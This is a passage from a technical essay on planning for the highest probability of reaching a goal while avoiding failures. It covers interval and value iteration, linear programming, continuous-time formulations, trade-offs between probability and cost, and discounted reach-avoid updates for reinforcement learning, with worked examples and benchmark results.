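| 5 | 0.8885 | 0.8889 | 0.0004 |

For a fixed policy, the upper bound is the probability that the run has already succeeded plus the probability that it is still undecided. After three moves on the short route, these probabilities are 0.744 and 0.008, so the true value lies between 0.744 and 0.752.

*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a version that stops when the relative gap at the starting state is within a set limit, often a thousandth or a millionth. With a limit of a thousandth, our calculation stops after round 5. An engineer who only needs to know whether the robot can succeed with probability 0.85 could stop after round 3.

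The upper bound requires the two earlier steps. If we had left the pit's upper bound at one, the upper bounds at s0 and s1 would never fall below one. The upper bound at s0 would also stay at one if we let the robot wait and didn't remove the trap. Interval iteration can also be slow. For the machine that rarely finishes, it needs about 3.5 million rounds to narrow the gap between the bounds to 0.001.

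*Optimistic value iteration* often saves work by guessing the upper bound. It first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses slightly higher values and updates them once. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, by the same comparison we used for the least solution. In the two-route example, a guess of 0.89 for both s0 and s1 passes because the update gives 0.89 and 0.889. If a guess fails, the program iterates further and guesses again.

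### Starting from any guess

Planning can start from existing estimates of the values. Ordinary value iteration can get stuck if an estimate is too high, but Kolobov and colleagues give an algorithm that converges to the correct values from any starting guess.

The algorithm first applies ordinary updates until the values stop changing. It then builds a graph of the actions that look best under those values, including ties, and checks it for traps. If the value at s0 has settled at 0.95, waiting is the only best action there, so the graph has no path from s0 to the goal and the value fails the check. At 8/9, the long route ties with waiting, so the graph has a path. When the values fail the check, the algorithm changes them to remove the trap and returns to ordinary updates.

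Initial estimates that are too high can still let a search skip many states. When the starting state is known, Kolobov and colleagues' search method FRET explores only the actions with the highest current estimates. Suppose the robot could also go through a warehouse with 10,000 states, and we know in advance that its probability of success that way is at most 0.5. The estimate for the long route always stays above 0.5, so FRET never has to examine the warehouse. If an initial estimate were too low, FRET might discard a good route, so its guarantee requires initial estimates that are never below the true probabilities.

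### Linear programming

The least solution is also the answer to a *linear program*, which is the problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. We give each state a variable, require it to be at least as large as the value of each action in that state, and minimise the sum of the variables.

For the two-route example, let v0 and v1 be the values of the start and the corridor. The conditions are

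- short route: v0 ≥ 0.6 + 0.2 v0, so v0 ≥ 0.75
- long route: v0 ≥ 0.9 v1 + 0.1 v0, so v0 ≥ v1
- waiting: v0 ≥ v0, which is always true
- corridor: v1 ≥ 0.8 + 0.1 v1, so v1 ≥ 8/9.

The smallest values that meet the conditions are v0 = v1 = 8/9. The conditions for the waiting action and the pit are always true, so they exclude no values. The minimisation therefore still brings v0 down to the least solution, and it sets the pit's value to zero.

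Linear programming is the only method Hartmanns and colleagues know of that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Value iteration can take exponentially long, as can *policy iteration*, which computes the value of one policy, switches to any better actions, and repeats. For example, if policy iteration starts with the short route, it calculates a value of 0.875 for the long route, compared with 0.75 for the short one. It switches, computes the new policy's value of 8/9, and finds no better action.

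### Which method works best in practice?

Hartmanns and colleagues compared these methods on 80 benchmark problems in two model checkers, Storm and mcsta, with a 15-minute time limit. They counted a result as wrong if its relative error was above 0.001.

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest. In Storm it solved 74 problems correctly and got five wrong, and in mcsta it solved 72 and got seven wrong. The versions with reliable stopping rules gave no wrong answers in Storm. In mcsta they each gave between two and 13, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for merging traps. The best linear programming solver, Gurobi, solved only 47 problems in its better configuration and got one wrong. It returned no answer for most of the others.

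Linear programming was usually slower despite its better theoretical guarantee, but the ranking depends on the problems. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better than value iteration on a separate set of problems from a system that monitors risks while a machine is running. Those problems often send the agent back to its starting state, so information about success spreads slowly.

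A method that is exact in theory can also fail because computers round numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of problems in which an agent moves along one of two chains of n states. Each step forward has a 0.5 chance of sending it back to the start. The agent can also gamble at any point, which ends the run with equal chances of success and failure. The best policy mostly keeps moving and succeeds with probability 2/3. But progress along the chains is so unlikely that rounding easily erases its benefits. With chains of length 20, ordinary value iteration reported 0.5. Linear programming solvers began giving wrong answers at different lengths, and Gurobi with default settings failed on chains longer than 18.

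Stricter tolerances in the solver delayed the failures but didn't prevent them. Programs that use exact fractions avoid this kind of error but are much slower. In the main comparison, the exact version of value iteration solved only 25 of the 80 problems. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic value iteration as the default, which seems reasonable. When a safety decision depends on a small difference in probability, it makes sense to also check the answer with exact arithmetic.

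### Continuous states

All of these methods need a finite list of states, but a vehicle's position can take infinitely many values. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a point on a line moves at each step by a chosen amount between −1 and 1, plus standard normal noise. It has to reach the target interval from −1 to 1 without leaving the safe interval from −3 to 3.

With one step left, the best control pushes the point as close to zero as possible. From position 2, it can aim for 1, and the noise then puts the point in the target with probability 0.48. With two steps left, the probability is about 0.75, but computing it already requires numerical integration because we must average over all the places where the first step might end.

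A common approach, *gridding*, divides the safe set into small cells and represents each cell by one point. This gives a finite Markov decision process, which we can solve with the backward recursion. Kariotoglou and colleagues note that gridding can give explicit error bounds if the transition probabilities don't change too abruptly from one state to the next.

Suppose that moving the starting point by a distance d changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most hd. If every point in a cell is within d of the cell's representative, using the representative adds an error of at most hd at each step. Averaging and taking a maximum don't enlarge the error carried back from later steps, so the total error after N steps is at most Nhd.

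For the point on the line, h is about 0.4. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over ten steps, we need d = 0.0025, so each cell can be 0.005 wide. The part of the safe set outside the target has length 4, so 800 cells are enough. As with the Hamilton-Jacobi grids, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The set of controls may need a grid too, although in this example we know the best control.

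The bound also grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't cover a problem without a deadline. To cover one, we would also have to bound the probability that the run is still undecided after N steps.

Kariotoglou and colleagues avoid the grid by using linear programming. In the continuous problem, any function that is at least as large as the value of every action in every state is an upper bound on the best probability. They look for the smallest such function among weighted sums of a few chosen functions, such as bell curves, so the program only has to find the weights. Every state and action adds an inequality, giving infinitely many, so they enforce only a random sample. The resulting function satisfies most of the remaining inequalities with high probability, but it may fall below the true value in some states.

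Other methods learn from simulated transitions. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* derives error bounds for one such method. These bounds are generally tighter than those for grid-based methods, but they hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Continuous time

If time is continuous too, the recursion becomes a differential equation, as it did in the deterministic case. A *diffusion* is a process that drifts in a direction the agent can influence while random noise pushes it about at every instant. In one dimension, we write

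dX = f(X, u) dt + σ(X, u) dW,

where f is the drift under control u, σ is the strength of the noise, and W is *Brownian motion*, the standard model of continuous random movement.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues turn the reach-avoid problem into an *exit-time problem*. The process stops when it enters the target or the unsafe set, or when it reaches the deadline. The payoff is 1 if the process is in the target when it stops and 0 otherwise, so the highest expected payoff is the highest probability of success, V(t, x).

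To find the equation for V, consider a very short time h. The drift moves the process by fh, and we can treat the noise as moving it up or down by σ√h with equal probability. The present value must equal the best average of the two values that can follow:

V(t, x) = max_u ½ [V(t + h, x + fh + σ√h) + V(t + h, x + fh − σ√h)].

If V is smooth, we can expand the right-hand side for small h. The first-order effects of the noise cancel, but the second-order effects remain, and we get

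∂V/∂t + max_u { f ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x² } = 0.

The value is one on the target and zero on the unsafe set. At the deadline, it is also zero everywhere outside the target. In higher dimensions, the slope becomes a gradient, and the last term includes the second derivatives in all directions.

The first two terms also appear in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with a minimum instead of a maximum because low values were better there. The third term is new, and it raises the average where the graph of V curves upwards and lowers it where the graph curves downwards.

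At the deadline, V jumps from one to zero at the edge of the target, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a form of viscosity solution that allows jumps. They also justify using standard numerical solvers, even though most of these assume continuous solutions. They test the approach on a noisy version of Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a boat has to steer through a current.

We can check the equation on a case with a known answer. Let the process be Brownian motion between 0 and 1, with no drift, no control and no deadline. The target is 1 and the unsafe set is 0. Since V doesn't depend on time, the equation reduces to ½V″ = 0, so V is a straight line. V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1, so V(x) = x. A process that starts at 0.3 reaches 1 before 0 with probability 0.3.

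An argument about averages gives the same answer. Without drift, the average position stays at 0.3. The process eventually stops at 1 with probability p or at 0 otherwise, so its average final position is p, and p must be 0.3. The same result holds on a grid where a point moves left or right by 0.1 with equal probability, because the value at each position is the average of its neighbours' values, and V(x) = x satisfies this exactly.

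Now let the agent choose a drift between −1 and 1, with σ = 1. The value rises towards the target, so the maximum in the equation always selects a drift of 1. The equation becomes V′ + ½V″ = 0, and its solution with the same values at the ends is

V(x) = (1 − e^(−2x)) / (1 − e^(−2)).

From 0.3, the agent now reaches the target first with probability 0.52.

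## Should an agent simply maximise this probability?

Calculating κ* also gives a policy that achieves it, but an agent may have good reasons not to follow that policy. In the two-route example, the long route succeeds more often but takes longer. Whether the robot should take it depends on how much the extra time matters and how bad each kind of failure is, and κ includes neither.

### The case for maximising κ

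Anyone can check a claim about κ by counting. If a designer claims κ is 0.89, about 890 of 1,000 runs should succeed cleanly. A total reward is harder to interpret. Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for reaching the goal and deducts 5 for the cliff, 2 for the pit and 1 for each move. The short route then scores 5.4 on average and the long route 6.4, but the scores don't show how often either route succeeds. They also depend on the designer's arbitrary choice of points. If the designer deducted 3 points per move instead of 1, the short route would score higher.

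Ringstrom and Schrater argue that rewards become harder to define as the state gains more parts. The honey badger's designer would have to decide how much thirst a flower is worth, and might have to revise the answer whenever the task or the world changed. With κ, the designer only has to say what counts as success and what is forbidden. This still takes judgement, such as how hard a robot may brush against a vase, but the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one thing is worth giving up for another.

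Success should also be measured separately from cost because an agent that only minimises average cost may choose an action that usually fails. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with two sensible actions and a bad one. The sensible actions each lead to the goal with probability 0.95, at average costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The bad action gives the agent an immediate reward of one unit but leads to a dead end with probability 0.95. Its average cost is −0.9, so an agent that minimises cost chooses it. If staying in the dead end cost one unit per step, every policy would have an infinite expected cost, so expected cost could not be used to choose between them.

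### Probability first, then time

Maximising κ alone does not break ties between policies. A robot might have two equally reliable routes, one of which takes a minute and the other a week. The usual remedy is to first find the policies with the highest probability of success, then choose the one that takes the least time or uses the fewest resources.

In Ringstrom and Schrater's version, the second stage multiplies each possible success time by its probability and minimises the sum. This sum, which equals κ times the average time of a successful run, is about 0.94 for the short route and 1.98 for the long one. A policy can lower the sum by succeeding less often, so the sum is useful only for comparing policies with the same κ.

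Kolobov et al. and Teichteil-Königsbuch each proposed the rule in 2012, using costs instead of times. Kolobov et al. motivate it with an ascent of Mount Everest. If the climbers put an infinite price on their lives and every route could kill them, every route has an infinite expected cost. They can still choose the route most likely to get them to the top and, among equally likely routes, the cheapest.

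To find the average cost of a successful run, Kolobov and colleagues adjust the transition probabilities to describe only the runs that succeed. They multiply each transition's probability by the next state's chance of success and divide by the present state's chance. In the corridor of the two-route example, the adjusted probability of moving to the goal is 0.8 × 1 ÷ (8/9) = 0.9. The probability of a slip stays at 0.1, and the probability of entering the pit becomes zero. A successful robot therefore spends an average of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 moves in the corridor and another 1.11 at the start, for a total of 2.22. The same calculation for the short route gives 1.25. Because the adjustment removes the dead ends, standard shortest-path methods can then be applied.

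The rule still chooses the long route, because it never compares the times of policies with different success probabilities.

Leaving out the cost of failed runs is debatable. Teichteil-Königsbuch considers those costs irrelevant to the choice of policy. But if two plans for a rover are equally likely to succeed, its operators might prefer the one whose failures happen on the first day rather than after a month of driving. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) describes a later version of the rule that also counts the costs of failed runs.

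When time matters, the designer can add a deadline to the goal, which can change the best route. A deadline is crude, though, because arriving a second late counts as complete failure and arriving an hour early counts as no better than arriving just in time.

### A tiny gain for any delay

Under the two-stage rule, even the smallest gain in probability outweighs any amount of time or money. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that the extra time or money can be arbitrarily large and the gain arbitrarily small. In their main example, a person wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. She can walk upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each attempt to swim one column across succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the current carries her one row closer to the waterfall.

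Suppose the river is five columns wide and each row is one metre. If she walks 20 metres before she swims, she reaches the waterfall only if the current carries her down 20 times before she moves across five times. The probability of this is about one in 20 billion. The two-stage rule still sends her to the bridge, because she is certain to get across that way.

Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that maximising κ encourages "overly cautious policies", and they leave a better-calibrated treatment of risk to future work. Otsubo makes the same criticism of the planning versions. Each of the several ways to allow a trade-off requires a number that κ was supposed to make unnecessary.

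### A price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues also consider failures that carry a finite penalty D, like missing the concert. In this version, the agent incurs the penalty when it enters a dead end, and it minimises its total expected cost.

In the simplest form of this idea, a state from which the agent can still succeed may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), for some small positive ε, and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, while a dead end costs D. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is always ε. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D, so that no state costs more than D.

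In the two-route example, let each move cost 1 and let both the cliff and the pit cost D. The expected costs are

- short route: 1.25 + 0.25 D
- long route: 2.22 + 0.11 D.

The long and short routes are equally good when the penalty for failure, D, is seven moves. The robot should take the long route if D is higher, and the short route if D is between 5/3 and 7. If D is below 5/3, it should give up immediately.

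Kolobov and colleagues state that, for any problem, a large enough penalty D produces the same optimal policies as the two-stage rule. The two methods do agree on the probability of success, but they can break ties differently. Suppose plan A costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Plan B leads, with equal probability, to an easy road or a hard one. The easy road costs 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the hard road costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.1. Both plans succeed half the time. Over successful runs, plan B costs 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 on average, so the two-stage rule chooses it. Over all runs, it costs 1.75 on average, so a finite penalty favours plan A however large D is. Freire and Delgado are more careful, claiming agreement on cost only between policies that are certain to succeed.

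If the penalty D is too small, actions with very different reliability can have the same expected cost. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues with D = 4, one action costs 3 and always succeeds, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. Including the penalty, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Freire and Delgado prove that no value of D is large enough for every problem. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but say it is usually easy to guess. In their tests on 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 always gave a policy that was also optimal under the two-stage rule, and the program found it at least ten times faster. The penalty is therefore a practical shortcut even for someone who wants the highest probability.

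### A limit on failure, or a utility for each run

A designer may find it easier to say how much risk is acceptable than to assign a numerical penalty to failure. Otsubo's method minimises cost among the policies that fail with probability at most ε. With a limit of 0.25, the robot may always take the short route. With a limit of 0.2, it must sometimes take the long route. If the cost is the average number of moves over all runs, the best policy takes the short route with probability 0.64 and the long route otherwise. This policy fails with probability 0.2 and needs 1.6 moves on average. Otsubo shows that a random choice between fixed policies is the general form of the solution. Choosing at random makes sense for a fleet of delivery robots, but it would be harder to justify to a patient whose ambulance was assigned the riskier route.

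Freire and Delgado instead give each run a utility of u(C), where C is its total cost, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between fixed limits. If K is larger than the distance between those limits, every success has a higher utility than every failure, whatever their costs. The agent can still accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a much lower cost.

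K determines how much probability of success the agent will give up for a lower cost. Suppose that u lies between 0 and 1, and that one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The two-stage rule chooses the first policy, and so does the agent if K is above 89, whatever the costs. If K is smaller, the agent may choose the second. If K = 1, the agent can prefer a risky policy to one that is certain to succeed only if the risky policy succeeds at least half the time.

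This approach makes planning harder because the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. If u flattens out at high costs, a driver who has been on the road for eight hours loses little utility by taking a safe detour that she would have refused at the start. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* describes such policies as non-Markovian. A planner can restore the Markov property by including the accumulated cost in the state, as with the taxi's fuel.

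### When some failures are worse than others

So far the cliff and the pit have counted as equally bad. Suppose the robot can also take a ledge, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and falls over the cliff with probability 0.1. The ledge's κ is slightly higher than the long route's 0.889, so a robot that maximises κ takes the ledge. It accepts a one-in-ten chance of destruction to gain about one percentage point, when the worst that can happen on the long route is a fall into the pit, from which somebody can rescue it with a ladder.

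Treating all failures alike can also make an agent too cautious. If a delivery robot must not touch the kerb, a light touch counts as losing the whole delivery under κ, so the robot may make a long detour to avoid one. Ringstrom and Schrater's concession about caution covers this case, but maximising κ also makes a planner too careless about catastrophic violations.

The carelessness is worst when the agent could decline the task. If it declines, its κ is zero, so it prefers any plan with some chance of success, even one that almost certainly ends in disaster. The Everest example has this problem. Climbers who put infinite value on their lives wouldn't climb the mountain, so the rule is useful only for choosing how to climb once they have decided to go.

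Ringstrom and Schrater can reply that the termination distribution η keeps the endings separate, so a planner can give each one its own weight. If the goal is worth 1, the pit 0 and the cliff −1, the ledge scores 0.8 and the long route 0.889. But the planner does this calculation after it has found its policies. If it has kept only the policy with the highest κ, it has already discarded the long route. The planner would have to use the weights, or a separate limit on violations, while it searches for a policy.

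### Is it an alternative to reward?

Maximising κ differs little from standard reinforcement learning, although Ringstrom and Schrater present their equations as a reward-free alternative to it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise, the run ends at the first termination event, and there is no discounting. Its expected total reward is then 1 × κ + 0 × (1 − κ) = κ. Teichteil-Königsbuch notes this equivalence. The equivalence also holds for goal and constraint functions with values between zero and one, if we add the separate final states for success and violation described earlier.

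The equivalence fails if the agent discounts its reward, as most reinforcement learning agents do. If success after t moves is worth γ^t, the values of the two routes are

- short route: 0.6γ / (1 − 0.2γ)
- long route: 0.72γ² / (1 − 0.1γ)².

| Discount factor γ | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.704 | 0.793 |
| 0.9 | 0.659 | 0.704 |
| 0.8 | 0.571 | 0.544 |

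The values cross at a γ of about 0.84. Below that, the discounted objective prefers the short route, which succeeds less often.

The reversal makes sense if we treat the discount as a risk of breakdown. If the robot broke down with probability 1 − γ on every move, its chance of reaching the goal would be exactly the discounted value. With γ = 0.8, it would have a one-in-five chance of breaking down on each move, so it would make sense to hurry. A designer who believes the robot faces that risk should include it, but choosing γ only to make the algorithm converge changes the problem by accident.

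For any particular problem, a discount factor close enough to one avoids the reversal, but Freire and Delgado prove that no fixed factor works for all problems. With γ = 0.99, for example, an agent prefers a 50% chance of success after one move (discounted value 0.495) to certain success after 100 moves (0.366).

The error from discounting always has the same sign, which can be useful. Otsubo's estimate of the probability of failure equals one minus the discounted value. On the long route with γ = 0.99, the estimate is 0.131, while the true probability is 0.111. Since the estimate is never too low, any policy that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true probability of failure within the limit.

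Ringstrom and Schrater's main answer to the comparison is that a reward value doesn't record which events produced it. With a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the cliff, the short route has the value 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. A route that succeeds with probability 0.625 and never goes near the cliff has the same value. This is a good reason to keep η, but a weaker reason to maximise κ, which is also a single number and doesn't distinguish the cliff from the pit. A planner can also compute η for a policy that maximises reward.

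### Does it refute expected utility?

An agent *maximises expected utility* if it gives every possible outcome a number and chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average. Some people in AI safety regard this as the "limit" of agency, meaning how an ideal agent would behave. A forum post argues that Ringstrom's 2022 paper refutes this idea, because the paper's agent preserves itself without maximising a reward.

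The post relies on a passage about video games that cap how much money a player can carry, for example at 999 coins. A standard reward for wealth keeps growing past the cap. Ringstrom's agent represents its wealth as part of the state, so the count stops at 999, as it does in the game. But a utility function can also depend on the player's actual number of coins. The example shows that some reward functions can misdescribe the world by keeping a running total, which is not a problem with expected utility.

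One commenter replied that rewards and utilities are different concepts, so an agent without rewards may still maximise expected utility. An agent that maximises κ does this. Its utility is one for a run that achieves the goal without a violation and zero for any other run, so its expected utility is κ.

The two-stage rule is an exception, though a narrow one. Suppose a robot can reach its goal with certainty in either one move or 1,000. It prefers one move. If the fast option has any risk of failure, however small, the robot switches to 1,000 moves. This violates expected utility theory's *continuity* axiom, which implies that a sufficiently small risk can't reverse a strict preference. So no single utility function reproduces the two-stage rule in every problem. A utility function can still select the most reliable policy in a particular problem, as the finite penalty does in the two-route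 example when D is above 7.

The poster answered the commenter with a different part of Ringstrom's theory. κ isn't useful for choosing between goals, because an agent could get a κ of one by picking a goal it had already achieved. Ringstrom's agent instead chooses goals by their effect on its *empowerment*, which measures how much influence its actions have over its future states. For example, a key is valuable because it opens up places the agent couldn't reach before. The poster argued that adding up empowerment over a lifetime doesn't produce a quantity that can sensibly be called utility.

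In Ringstrom and Schrater's 2025 formula, however, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected *gain* in empowerment. The gain depends only on where and when the plan starts and ends, so each choice maximises the average of a number assigned to each possible outcome. While the agent's model of the world stays the same, the gains from successive plans add up to its final empowerment minus its initial empowerment. An agent that always takes the largest immediate gain may miss a larger total, but this short-sightedness doesn't make it a counterexample. The poster's objection is stronger for an agent that keeps learning, because each change to its model also changes how it measures empowerment, so the gains no longer add up in this way.

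## Can reach-avoid values be learned without a model of the dynamics?

The methods above need a model that gives the possible next states for each action. Without a model, a robot can use reinforcement learning to estimate values from records of the actions it tried and where they led. But learning the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, which is at most zero where the agent can reach the target safely, requires a modified recursion because the original can converge to wrong values.

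### Why the original recursion is hard to learn

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the value of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the program calculates a new value from the margins at x and its current estimates at the next state x′, then adjusts Q(x, u) part of the way towards that value. The program can do this without a model of the dynamics because the robot has already reached x′. The designer still has to supply the margins ℓ and g.

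A program that uses the original recursion, V(x) = max{g, min{ℓ, min_u V(x′)}}, can't recover from some errors. In cell 7 of the drift example, the dead end where the robot can only stay put, many values satisfy the recursion, so the calculation has to start from max{ℓ, g}. A neural network can start there too, but training it on one state also changes its estimates for other states. If one of these changes moves V(7) to −1, more experience in cell 7 won't correct it.

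An update is a *contraction* if it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of values by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same answer from any starting values. The original update isn't a contraction, because if one program starts V(7) at −1 and another starts it at 0.5, the two values stay 1.5 apart forever.

### The discounted update

Fisac, Lugovoy and others solved this problem for safety alone in 2019, in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. With our signs, their update is

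V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ max{g(x), min_u V(x′)}.

Hsu and colleagues extended it to reach-avoid problems:

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ℓ(x), g(x)} + γ max{g(x), min{ℓ(x), min_u V(x′)}}.

The discount factor γ can be interpreted as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run stops and its score is max{ℓ, g} at the current state.

This update is a contraction. If two sets of values differ by at most D in any state, their minimums over the next action also differ by at most D. Taking the minimum with the same ℓ, or the maximum with the same g, can't increase the difference. The update then multiplies each result by γ and adds the same term to both, so the updated values differ by at most γD.

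In cell 7, the discounted update has only one solution, 0.5. If V(7) starts at −1 and γ = 0.9, each round reduces the error by a tenth, and the value becomes positive after 11 rounds. If γ = 0.99, it becomes positive after 110 rounds.

Hsu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the correct discounted values with probability one, provided that the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. Their printed formula for Q takes a maximum over the next action, which must be a misprint, since their equation for V has a minimum.

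### The effect of γ in the drift example

Discounting has a price, which we can calculate exactly in the drift example. In cell 5, max{ℓ, g} is 0.5, and a short hop leads to the target, where V = −0.5. Therefore

V(5) = 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.5γ = 0.5 − γ.

If γ is below 0.5, V(5) is positive, so cell 5 counts as infeasible even though the target is one hop away. From cell 3, the robot has to go through cell 5, which gives

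V(3) = 2.5(1 − γ) + γ(0.5 − γ) = 2.5 − 2γ − γ².

This is zero or less only if γ is at least about 0.87. The same calculation for the other cells gives the following values:

| Cell | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | Smallest γ at which the cell counts as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.35 | −0.06 | −0.41 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −0.42 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 0.26 | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.46 | 0.871 |
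| 5 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.49 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | any |

Cells 4 and 7 have positive values for every γ below one, so the update never wrongly counts a cell as feasible.

Longer tasks need a γ closer to 1. If a robot starts 100 cells from its target, moves one cell at a time and has the same kind of target margin, γ has to be about 0.9999, and an error can then take about 6,900 rounds to halve. Hsu and colleagues found that training was extremely slow if they started with a γ as high as 0.99. In some experiments, they started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of the training.

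### Why the error is on the safe side

The discounted feasible set always lies inside the true one. In the original recursion, the value of stopping now is max{ℓ, g}, and the option to continue can only lower it. The discounted update averages the recursion's result with max{ℓ, g}, which cannot lower that result. The discounted value is therefore at least as high as the true V everywhere, so any state where it is zero or less is truly feasible.

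By the same argument, raising γ can only add states to the set. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set approaches the true one as γ approaches one, provided the true set has an interior and V is not flat along its boundary.

The 2019 safety update has no such guarantee. For safety alone, the original recursion gives the worst margin from now on, which is never better than the present margin, so averaging the two makes the future look safer than it is. If the robot in the drift example could make only short hops, it would land on the obstacle immediately after leaving cell 3. The discounted safety value of cell 3 would then be γ − 0.5, so the cell would count as safe for any γ up to 0.5.

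### How well do neural networks learn it?

Hsu and colleagues trained neural networks with the discounted update on several simulated systems, then ran the learned policies to check the networks' predictions. A *false success* is a state from which the network predicts success but its policy fails, and a *false failure* is the reverse.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
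|---|---|---|---|
| Car, tighter turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car, wider turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact solution of the discounted equation would contain no false successes, so the false successes come from the network's approximation and from suboptimal policies. They are more dangerous than false failures and were more common in all four cases.

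For the cars, Hsu and colleagues simulated the learned policy from each state before relying on that state, and used the outcome instead of the network's prediction. This reduced the false-success rate to zero by construction, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. But it requires an accurate simulator, so the robot again needs a model of the dynamics.

Simulation is also less conclusive when there is an opponent. In the attacker-defender game, one car tries to reach a target before the other catches it. Hsu and colleagues took some of the states where the learned attacker beat the learned defender and searched through 59,049 sequences of actions for the defender. In 33% of these states, they found one that stopped the attacker. The simulations had correctly shown the outcome against the learned defender, but V is supposed to describe the outcome against the best possible defender.

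They also compared their update with ordinary reinforcement learning on a particle that moves upwards at a constant speed and can only steer sideways. The ordinary learner received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe set. The reach-avoid learner ended with a higher success rate than the ordinary learner with a penalty of 1, and learned much faster than the ordinary learner with a penalty of 0.1. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the ordinary learner failed to steer around them from below.

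Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the objective, because a sum of rewards is only a proxy for reaching the target safely. I think the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Some sums describe the task correctly, since an undiscounted reward of 1 for success gives exactly κ if the run stops at the first termination event. In the experiment, the ordinary learner used a γ of 0.95 and the reach-avoid learner used 0.9999, and in one version the ordinary learner's runs continued after collisions. Margins probably make learning easier, because they measure how close a run came to the target even when it missed. But the experiment doesn't separate this advantage from the effect of the different settings.

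### Discounting the margins instead

Li and colleagues avoid the bias by discounting the margins themselves. They multiply both margins at time t by e^(−λt), where λ is a positive decay rate, and then score the run as before. They write the rate as γ, so a larger γ in their paper means more discounting. The factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of either margin, and the feasible set is exact for every λ.

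In discrete time, with γ = e^(−λ) for each step, the recursion is

V(x) = max{g(x), min{ℓ(x), γ min_u V(x′)}}.

This update is also a contraction with factor γ. In the drift example, a feasible cell that is k hops from the target has the value −0.5γ^k. With γ = 0.5, cells 6, 5, 3 and 1 have the values −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625. All four count as feasible, whereas the earlier update with γ = 0.8 missed cells 1 and 3.

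The dead end, cell 7, has the value zero, so a state should count as feasible only if its value is strictly below zero. This makes distant states hard to recognise as feasible. With γ = 0.5, a state 20 hops from the target has a value of about −0.0000005. The sign is correct, but a neural network with errors of 0.01 couldn't distinguish the state from a dead end. Long tasks therefore still need a γ close to one.

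The starting values still matter if the calculation stops after finitely many rounds. If V(7) starts at −1, it becomes −0.5, then −0.25, and keeps approaching zero. It stays negative, so cell 7 counts as feasible after any number of rounds. Starting from max{ℓ, g} avoids this, because the value then approaches zero from above. Li and colleagues' grid solver raises any starting guess to at least max{ℓ, g}.

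If the discounting is too strong, the values can stop changing noticeably before the solver has calculated the intermediate values that the controller needs. Li and colleagues call this "false convergence" and show it in their experiments. In one, a point on a line moves at a speed of up to 1 and has to reach the interval between −1 and 1 without leaving the interval between −2 and 2. From near the edge of the outer interval, this takes one second, or 50 steps of the solver. The values stopped changing noticeably after 85 steps with λ = 1, but after only 6 with λ = 100.

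Li and colleagues also tested a car with three state variables and a disturbance that pushes it sideways. Raising λ from 1.5 to 10,000 reduced the average computing time from 75.83 seconds to 1.9 seconds. The controllers reached the target safely with λ = 1.5 and λ = 3. With λ between 5 and 20, the computed values oscillated sharply near the obstacles, and the boundary of the feasible set became inaccurate. They suggest choosing λ between one and three times the dynamics' *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate and is 1 for this car.

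All of these calculations used a grid and known dynamics. The contraction proof makes the update suitable for reinforcement learning, but the experiments don't test how well a network learns reach-avoid values from samples.

### From an exact update to a learning method

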